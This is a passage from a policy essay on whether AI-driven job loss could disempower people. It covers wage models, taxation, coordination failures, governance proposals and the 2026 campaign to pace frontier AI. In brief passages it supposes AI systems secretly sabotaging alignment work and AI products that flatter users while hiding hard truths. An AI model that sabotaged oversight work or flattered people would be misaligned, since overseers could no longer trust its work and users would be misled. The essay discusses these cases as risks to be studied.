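| $2 | 10 cents | 20 cents | $2 |

People are fully employed in every row, but their hourly wage is a tenth of the AI's hourly rent because the AI does ten times as many inspections per hour. Wages can therefore be high only if AI time stays expensive, for instance because chips are scarce and have more valuable uses. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a model of the whole economy. People may keep some inessential work, but their wages approach the value of the computing power that could replace them.

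Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard economic model to ask how far wages might fall. Output depends on technology (A), labour (L), capital such as factories and roads (K), and land, which nobody can make more of. AI that can do any job acts like extra labour. With invented but reasonable values for how much each input matters, the wage is proportional to:

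A × L^(−0.4) × K^0.3

If AI multiplied the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 84%. If capital also grew a hundredfold, they would fall by only 37%, and a 58% improvement in technology would offset that fall. Wages would therefore crash only if AI labour grew much faster than capital and technology. Barnett thinks wages could well rise for many years first, but guesses that they have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

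Prices matter as well as wages. A person could live on the $2 a day in the last row of the table if AI cut the cost of food and shelter below that. A commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to Oks, points out that the outcome depends on whether wages or prices fall faster. Manufactured goods would probably get much cheaper, but Barnett argues that food might not if AI companies outbid farmers for land and energy.

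None of this seems imminent. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" scenario in which AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, wages for cognitive work are only 11.5% lower even in that scenario, and other wages grow faster. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring people about jobs, but the result is consistent with the small effects economists have measured so far.

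The reply to Oks accepts that bottlenecks will protect many jobs until about 2029, but predicts that they will weaken in the early 2030s as new companies build around AI from the start. It mainly argues that people can keep their jobs and still lose pay, bargaining power and the chance to gain experience, while the owners of AI collect most of the gains. Similarly, when manufacturing moved to China, total output grew, but many American factory workers never recovered.

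Oks's case is good evidence against mass unemployment in the next few years, and so against the first step of the instability version. It is much weaker evidence against lost leverage, which depends on how much employers need people rather than on how many they employ. If the inspectors in the example went on strike, their employer could rent AI at the same price and lose nothing. Workers at a true bottleneck could stop production by striking, so they would earn higher wages.

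### Taxes and shared ownership

If AI made most people's labour nearly worthless, somebody would still receive the income AI generated. If output rose to $200,000 per person and a government collected a quarter of it, the government could pay everyone $50,000 a year without their having to work. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because wages aren't their only source of income. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they work for Mechanize, which aims to automate work, but the conclusion is consistent with the economics.

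Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the same point against Kulveit and colleagues. People own the capital, he argues, so when wages disappear the income goes to human owners and not to AI systems. If AI systems somehow earned money, governments could tax more than half of it. He also suggests giving everyone a sum from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the yearly return. People would then have an income that the government didn't have to approve again each year.

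Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would have to rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered that people who can work can survive losing their savings, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good answer because wages are a second source of security, and redistribution would replace them with more property or income that depends on the state.

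The plan also relies on institutions to correct each other's failures. The state protects people from the economy by taxing AI companies, voters hold the state accountable, and a free press and public debate keep voters informed. But if AI companies fund the campaigns and AI systems write most of what people read, the growing role of AI weakens all three safeguards. Three safeguards that each had a 10% chance of failing would all fail together only 1 time in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but the chance could be close to 1 in 10 if a single cause could make them all fail.

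Davidson asks why institutions that start out fairly healthy wouldn't support each other instead. Sometimes they do, as in Norway, which already had a strong democracy when it found oil and has saved much of the proceeds in a public fund. Alaska is less encouraging. It pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap. Alaskans could still vote and had jobs, and people with neither would have had much less protection.

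Redistribution is therefore a strong answer to the instability version, where the immediate problem is lost income. It only partly answers the lost-leverage version, and it depends on governments acting before people lose the power to demand it. Assets that people own in their own names are probably safer than a yearly payment, since a government would have to confiscate them openly. Mowshowitz also warns that AI income may be hard to identify and tax if AI systems act through human front men.

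### If AI does what people want, can't they use it to stop the slide?

If AI systems reliably serve people, people can ask them for warnings and help. If they don't, the danger is misalignment, and job loss is secondary. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose control by accident if truthful, superhuman advisers were telling them what was about to happen. These leaders are few, deal with one another repeatedly, and would all want to avoid losing control. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

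He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on the problem. If those systems were fairly trustworthy, they would soon make their successors more trustworthy. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, that would be the familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

Kulveit replied that by "aligned" most people mean AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that this isn't enough. A government's AI systems would serve the government as an institution, not the people who nominally run it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how it is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their powers gradually or by accident. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was beheaded. That would make the history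 of the monarchy closer to a violent AI takeover than to a quiet loss of influence.

A better reply is that AI can serve each person faithfully and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a year while people check their AI systems' decisions. If one drops the checks, it earns $15 million and its rival $2 million. If both drop them, each earns $5 million. Each company earns more by dropping the checks, whatever its rival does, and an honest AI adviser would tell it so. Mowshowitz expects this pressure to push people out of decisions at every level, without any AI system disobeying an instruction.

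The two companies could agree to keep the checks, and AI might help them negotiate and enforce the agreement. Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy, because governments can regulate companies and only a few states lead in AI. But when he argued the other side, he found the case stronger than he had expected. In his scenario, some 20 AI companies compete across several rival countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop selling AI that tells hard truths, and eventually the companies believe their own flattering systems. He still considers this scenario unlikely.

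This is the most damaging objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence together. It doesn't apply to power concentration, which Davidson considers a serious danger. It also separates misalignment from job loss too sharply. One commenter pointed out that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while the economy still needed people. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, makes a similar point about governments in an interview with Robert Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If he is right, people's loss of economic value makes every other failure more dangerous, including misaligned AI.

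### Will AI spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing a capability, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to be directing and checking AI.

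Their argument is mainly about adoption, so AI's rapid progress since they wrote doesn't refute it. But AI may be adopted faster than electricity was, because it arrives over the internet, needs no new buildings for most office work, and can help companies reorganise. The figures for entry-level hiring suggest that some employers have changed their behaviour within a few years.

How quickly AI eliminates jobs greatly affects what governments can do. If it eliminated 2% of the remaining jobs each year and nothing replaced them, half would be gone after about 34 years, enough time for eight elections four years apart. At 10% a year, half would be gone in under seven years, enough time for one or two. Pace also matters in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages keep rising if automation is slow enough.

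Sienicki and Sienicki agree that institutions can learn. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all developed better standards as people came to understand their dangers. But these cases show only that adaptation is possible. Institutions can improve every year and still fall further behind, and keeping pace doesn't help if the safeguards were too weak to begin with.

Slow changes can also be dangerous, as climate change has been even though governments have known about it for decades. Davidson suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, when people will understand the problem better and have stronger AI to help. That would be reasonable if the harm became obvious while it was still reversible. Mowshowitz thinks people could permanently lose control well before they started dying, if robotics proves difficult and other physical limits hold AI back. The harm might not be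 obvious during that time, because people could be rich and comfortable while they were losing the means to object.

Slow adoption is a strong objection to the instability version of the economic pathway, which requires jobs to disappear faster than people can find new ones. It is a weaker objection to the version about lost leverage and a very weak one to the version about power concentration. Many thousands of employers would have to decide to replace millions of office workers, but one government could decide to automate its police and army.

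### Does calling job loss "existential" weaken the term?

If every serious social problem counts as existential, the word no longer distinguishes the risks that nobody can recover from. Such a broad definition could also misdirect policy. Money meant for preventing catastrophe could go to ordinary employment programmes, or governments could start to judge employment programmes by their effect on human survival and neglect unemployed people whose problems don't threaten civilisation.

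Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who calls something an existential risk must explain why the loss would be permanent. People who say "mass unemployment is an existential risk" skip this step.

But the standard definitions of existential risk already cover permanent disempowerment, so Kulveit and colleagues are using the term in its usual sense. Applying it to the job losses that might lead to that outcome stretches it.

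The easiest way to avoid the mistake is to state the chances of severe job losses and permanent disempowerment separately. In the invented example used to compare ranking frameworks, AI had a 50% chance of causing severe job losses within a decade. If 1 in 1,000 of those cases ended in permanent disempowerment, job loss would add 0.05 percentage points to existential risk. That is half the 0.1% chance of extinction in the same example, so job loss would deserve attention from people who work on existential risk. In the other 999 cases, job loss would still be a good reason for employment policy, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe.

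This objection succeeds against careless language. It says nothing about whether the pathway exists.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreements

Most of these objections are partly forecasts, so later events should make them look stronger or weaker.

| Objection | Version it weakens most | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption isn't permanent | Instability | Politics recovers within about a decade in places with heavy AI job losses | Emergency powers outlast a crisis, and courts and voters can't remove them |
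| People will resist | Lost leverage | Workers win lasting limits on AI even where it could replace them | Strikes fail repeatedly in occupations that AI can do |
| People will keep their jobs | Instability | Wages keep up with output where AI can do most tasks | Experienced workers keep their jobs, but their real pay falls while output grows |
| Taxes and ownership can replace wages | Instability | Governments give people assets, and later governments leave them alone | Governments cut payments when budgets are tight, or AI income escapes tax |
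| Reliable AI would help people keep control | Lost leverage | Rivals use AI to negotiate limits that cost them money, and keep to them | Organisations with reliable AI still drop human checks to keep up with competitors |
| AI will spread slowly | Instability | Large job cuts come many years after AI becomes able to do the work | New AI-run companies quickly take most of the market from older ones |
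| "Existential" is the wrong word | None, since it concerns language | Catastrophe budgets pay for ordinary job schemes | Officials use the word only when they can name a permanent outcome and a route to it |

Some of this evidence would be available early enough to be useful. Economists already track real pay by age and occupation, and could compare it with the cost of having AI do the same work. If wages fell steadily towards that cost, it would be a warning that workers were losing leverage, even if unemployment stayed low.

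Evidence about reliable AI is harder to interpret. If a company drops human checks because its AI makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it, customers may be better off. Dropping the checks is a warning sign if managers wanted to keep them but couldn't afford to, or if managers later tried to restore them and found that nobody on the staff still understood the work.

Power concentration is missing from the second column because most of the objections concern labour markets, whereas a coup would depend on who controls the weapons. The most relevant evidence would be how many people a government needs in order to use force against its own citizens, and whether those people can still refuse an order.

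## Can catastrophic risk and employment share one governance agenda?

Governments have to decide how to handle catastrophic risk and job loss together, whether or not one could lead to the other. Some policies help with both, many help with only one, and a few reduce one danger by making the other worse.

### Four positions on what comes first

People who put catastrophe first argue that nobody could correct a catastrophic mistake afterwards. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car and not just slow down. The best-known public statement, issued by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, is milder. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war",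 which is compatible with supporting a large jobs programme.

Others put present harms first because people can already measure and address them. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects several such replies to the 2023 statement. The law professor Ryan Calo answered that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, making information less reliable and increasing the exploitation of natural resources. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research money and attention are limited, which is also the basis of the distraction argument.

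The Group of 77 puts access and development first. Its best argument is that countries without their own computing power or expertise cannot share in AI's benefits or check its dangers. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications added in *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* that even the internet is still not universally accessible, and that governments were still working out how to govern it when AI arrived.

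The World Internet Conference group assesses employment and existential risk in a single framework but gives a different response to each. Writers in Lawfare, a legal publication, argue for a joint agenda partly because they think legislators are unlikely to act if the people demanding regulation can't agree on why AI is dangerous. They also argue that present and future harms both require oversight at every stage, from design to changes after release.

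These positions conflict less than they seem. A government could spend the most money on catastrophic risk, pass employment rules first because they are ready, and still support access. The conflict is sharpest over resources a government can't divide, such as the one AI bill a legislature may have time for this year.

### Agreeing on a policy while disagreeing about why

Researchers have tried to reconcile the two camps since before ChatGPT. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists". He thought the more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. He proposed three joint projects:

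- making concern for society normal among AI researchers
- technical research that makes both present and future systems safer
- policies that build lasting expertise and institutions

Baum expected researchers' concern for society to outlast any particular technology, so those who began with present problems would take up long-term ones as they came closer. That has partly happened, since loss of control is now a practical problem for companies testing AI agents. But his proposal to divide researchers by whether they focus on benefiting society doesn't help a government choose between safety tests and wage insurance, because supporters of both have that aim.

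Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people working on present harms and people working on long-term risks have their own reasons to pay attention to each other. Policies and partnerships formed now could shape long-term outcomes, and long-term forecasting and contingency planning could help those working on present harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" hide several separate disagreements, including how capable the AI in question is, how certain its effects are and how extreme they would be. Employment concerns fall into both categories because the fall in entry-level hiring is happening now and is moderate, while a collapse of wages under full automation is uncertain but would be extreme.

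*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) offers the most useful proposal for legislators, an "incompletely theorized agreement". The term comes from constitutional law and describes a deal in which people support the same policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. One of the paper's examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies could endorse without settling where rights come from.

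A shared agenda makes sense when the underlying disagreement won't be resolved soon and the practical problem can't wait. Suppose a trade union and an AI safety group both want independent auditors inside AI companies. The union wants to know which jobs the next model could do, and the safety group wants to know whether the model deceives its testers. Both can support a bill requiring these auditors without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

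Stix and Maas suggest four areas for such agreements: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. Employment isn't one of them. That may be because the most direct help for workers is money, and people who support the same rule for different reasons won't necessarily pay for each other's programmes.

They also identify three weaknesses:

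- The agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where it ends. The union and the safety group would split as soon as the auditors had time for only one kind of test.
- An early deal can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.
- The parties may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything.

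The summit declarations show how easily the last of these happens. As a remedy, Stix and Maas propose agreeing on specific actions, such as a particular test that a product must pass.

Sætra and Danaher would start from ordinary risk management. A chemical company does not have to choose between cleaning up spills this year and preparing for the end of its carbon-intensive business. Their two principles are that effort should be proportionate to the risk and that responses to different risks should fit together. A government could also decide to tolerate a risk for now, as long as it had assessed that risk first.

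This advice is sensible for people who already accept that the risks are comparable, but Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics don't. The linguist Emily Bender says that people focused on extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and others regard quantifying risks as itself a political act. A shared risk matrix is unlikely to persuade these critics, and the faults of such matrices would give them good grounds to object. They might still support a specific rule, which is the advantage of Stix and Maas's approach.

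### Facts, forecasts or values?

How much agreement is possible depends on what people disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and 2026. They paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same subject, then looked for the claims that put each pair in conflict. The table covers only "root" disagreements, which would remain even if all the other disagreements between the two arguments were resolved.

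| What the two sides disagree about | Existential risk | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

(The small remainder concerns definitions.)

On existential risk, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. On employment, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether the labour market will correct itself. They also differ in their values, because they disagree about what a society owes to the people who lose from a change that benefits the average person.

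The podcast's guests don represent the world's governments, and language models sorted the arguments, although human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked. A bigger limitation is that the study compares optimists with pessimists about the same risk, rather than people who rank catastrophe first with people who rank jobs first. Values probably matter more in the dispute over which to rank first, since it partly depends on how much weight future generations deserve.

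Still, if forecasts are a large part of the problem, governments can write policies that take effect only when a forecast comes true. Wage insurance pays only people who have lost income, so someone who expects few job losses should also expect it to be cheap. Similarly, a rule can require stricter security once tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities. Optimists and pessimists can both accept such policies, though they would expect them to cost very different amounts.

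### Why first place doesn't mean the whole budget

A government can rank catastrophe well above employment and still spend a good deal on both. Suppose it has 100 units of money. Each doubling of spending on either aim buys the same gain, but the government values that gain four times as highly for catastrophe. If it spends x on catastrophe and y on employment, the total value is:

4 log₂ x + log₂ y, with x + y = 100

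The term log₂ counts doublings, so it rises by 1 each time spending doubles. One more unit for catastrophe adds value in proportion to 4/x, and one more unit for employment adds value in proportion to 1/y. If either were larger, the government could do better by moving money towards it. At the best split they are therefore equal:

4/x = 1/y, so x = 4y

With 100 units to spend, x is 80 and y is 20.

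| Catastrophe | Employment | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 28.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 29.6 |
| 95 | 5 | 28.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 26.5 |

Giving catastrophic risk 99 of the 100 budget units is worse than splitting the money equally. Raising its budget from 80 to 99 is only about a third of a doubling, while cutting the employment budget from 20 to 1 halves it more than four times.

One aim should take everything, or nearly everything, in four cases:

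- **Returns don't diminish.** If every unit buys the same gain however much the government has already spent, each unit should go to the aim with the higher value.
- **The other aim already has money.** If employment gets 25 units from another budget, catastrophe should get all 100 new ones, because 100 is four times 25.
- **Small amounts achieve nothing.** If a system for verifying a treaty costs 95 units and is useless half-built, the government should fund it properly or not at all.
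- **The values are extremely far apart.** If preventing catastrophe is worth a million times as much, employment's share of $100 billion is about $100,000. Bostrom's count of future lives can produce ratios like this.

The second case matters most in practice. American states already pay more than $30 billion a year in unemployment benefits. If all of that counted as spending on AI job loss, a government with these values should put all its new money into preventing catastrophe until spending on prevention reached $120 billion. If none of it counted, employment should get a fifth of the new money from the start. Most of those benefits go to people whose unemployment has nothing to do with AI, but the same system would pay people who lost their jobs to it, so part of the $30 billion should count.

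The formula is obviously flawed because it always allocates some money to both aims. It treats the first spending on each as enormously valuable, but a badly designed programme can waste its first billion as easily as its tenth.

### Which policies serve both aims?

The budget example assumes that each unit helps only one aim. Some policies help both, which is the best practical argument for planning for the two aims together.

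| Policy | What it does about catastrophe | What it does about employment |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals failing safeguards before a larger accident | Helps if reports also cover hiring, pay and monitoring at work |
| Outside evaluation | Finds dangerous capabilities | Shows which work AI can do before employers act on it |
| Limits on concentrated power | Makes a permanent seizure of power harder | Can spread AI income and give workers a choice of employers |
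| Slower deployment | Gives developers time to test | Gives workers time to retrain or move |
| Biosecurity screening | Makes it harder to obtain material for a pathogen | Nothing |
| Wage insurance | Little, unless job losses would cause serious instability | Replaces part of the lost pay |

Incident reporting is the easiest measure to agree on. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that already have laws on incident reporting and safety frameworks for frontier AI. The World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. But a reporting system built for cyberattacks won't record that an insurer has stopped hiring trainees. To cover employment as well, it would need a second form, and probably a second set of people to read it.

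Evaluators could save money by using some of the same tests for catastrophic risk and employment. For example, testing whether an AI agent can complete a week of skilled work unaided helps assess both the risk of losing control of AI and its possible effects on jobs. Companies would have to let evaluators share the results with labour ministries, which safety laws don't usually require.

Biosecurity screening clearly addresses catastrophic risk, while wage insurance addresses employment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with more than 100 contributors, includes the screening of commercial DNA orders among its priorities for biological security. A supplier that checks orders for dangerous sequences could stop an attacker even if an AI model had already provided the instructions. If a worker moves from a $60,000 job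 to a $40,000 one, wage insurance that covers half the difference pays $10,000 a year. Neither policy needs the other, so a legislature can pass them separately.

The aims sometimes conflict. Open models, for example, widen access but make misuse easier, because users can remove the safeguards. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. One compromise is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, currently the hardest safeguard to remove. This would preserve most of the access but make the models somewhat less useful to legitimate biologists.

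Safety research can also speed up job losses. Casper and Mindermann note that doubts about reliability and security are a leading reason businesses hold back from using AI agents, so progress on safety would encourage adoption. An agent that never leaks a customer's data, for example, is both safer and easier to use in place of a clerk. This isn't a reason to keep agents unreliable, but funding safety research won't automatically help workers, and governments should expect some successes in safety to increase the need for employment policy.

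Slower AI deployment has conflicting effects even within employment policy. It protects existing jobs for a while, but it delays the output that governments could tax to support people who lose theirs. It also delays medical advances that would save lives.

### The campaign to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by early August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described this as a request for help building the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, which is less than asking for a slowdown now.

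Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a letter whose signatories feared that AI could accelerate its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They wanted the option to gain time for security and oversight, and noted that competition discourages any company or country from acting alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman's wish for "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". A labour minister could want the same time for different reasons, so the letter is a promising basis for an incompletely theorized agreement.

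In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei listed serious economic disruption alongside loss of control and misuse in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and called on companies to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. The leaders of three other laboratories backed a slower pace the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described this as putting safety ahead of growth, even at a cost.

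In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must submit to testing and audits.
3. Outside evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.
5. Governments and industry must pace the frontier as a whole.

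He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that he proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

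Economic disruption is on Amodei's list of risks, but none of the five principles is an employment policy. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days covers what a model does inside an AI company, so the company could still sell the model during that time to a bank that wanted to replace its clerks. Workers would benefit only if later models arrived more slowly, and a delay of a few months would give them little time to learn a new occupation. A slowdown designed to protect jobs as well as reduce catastrophic risk would also need rules on deployment, or money for workers while it lasted.

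The proposals have drawn criticism from several sides. Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short for a danger on this scale and wants development to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

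David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, told CBS News in September that the fears were "becoming a panic". He would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, and thinks the companies can slow down without the government's help (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability works well for many ordinary harms because it makes companies pay for defects. But it does little to reduce catastrophic risk, because no court could compensate anyone after an extinction, or to protect employment, because a model that does a clerk's job well isn't defective.

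Sacks's objection to the details is stronger. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he warned a safety threshold of 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use, would burden smaller developers and help rich ones. If he is right, a rule meant to prevent catastrophe would further concentrate power. Legislators could avoid much of this by reserving the most expensive duties for companies with large revenues, as California does.

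The politics remain uncertain. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. Support from three competitors makes a law more feasible and Noah's worry about who writes it more pressing.

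### One body or several?

A single international body for AI could compare risks directly and notice when a safety rule harmed workers. It would also suit small countries that can't send experts to a dozen meetings. But it would need people who understand pathogens, cyberattacks, wage bargaining and social insurance. The United States already rejects global governance of AI, and any government that objected to one part of the body's work could hold up the rest.

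Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues for dividing the work because different organisations are best placed to deal with different risks. The World Internet Conference group would assign responsibility according to who controls a system, who has the information and who can respond. Chima wants AI governance to build on existing UN forums for the internet and technology, where governments, companies and civil society have learned to work together.

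| Body | What it does best | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| National AI safety institutes | Test frontier models, often with confidential access | Any role in wages or benefits, and usually the power to compel companies |
| International Labour Organization | Negotiate labour standards with governments, employers and workers | The means to test frontier models |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Assemble evidence and include every country | Binding powers and a military mandate |

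A division of labour seems better than a shared agenda, mainly because the two issues require such different work. Safety institutes have to keep some findings secret, such as how a model could help someone make a pathogen. The International Labour Organization needs open negotiations that employers and unions can trust.

The bodies would still have to exchange evidence. If a safety institute found that a new model could prepare a company's monthly accounts without help, it could tell labour ministries and the International Labour Organization before accountants began to lose work. Labour economists could tell the institute where companies had stopped using people to check AI decisions, which would help it judge how hard a faulty system would be to replace.

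The largest gap in this arrangement is that no institution covers power concentration. Safety institutes mostly test models, the International Labour Organization deals with work, and competition authorities can break up a company but have no authority over a government that automates its army. The UN consultations on priorities in 2027 could assign the civilian part of the problem to an institution, but governments would need another forum for the part that involves weapons.
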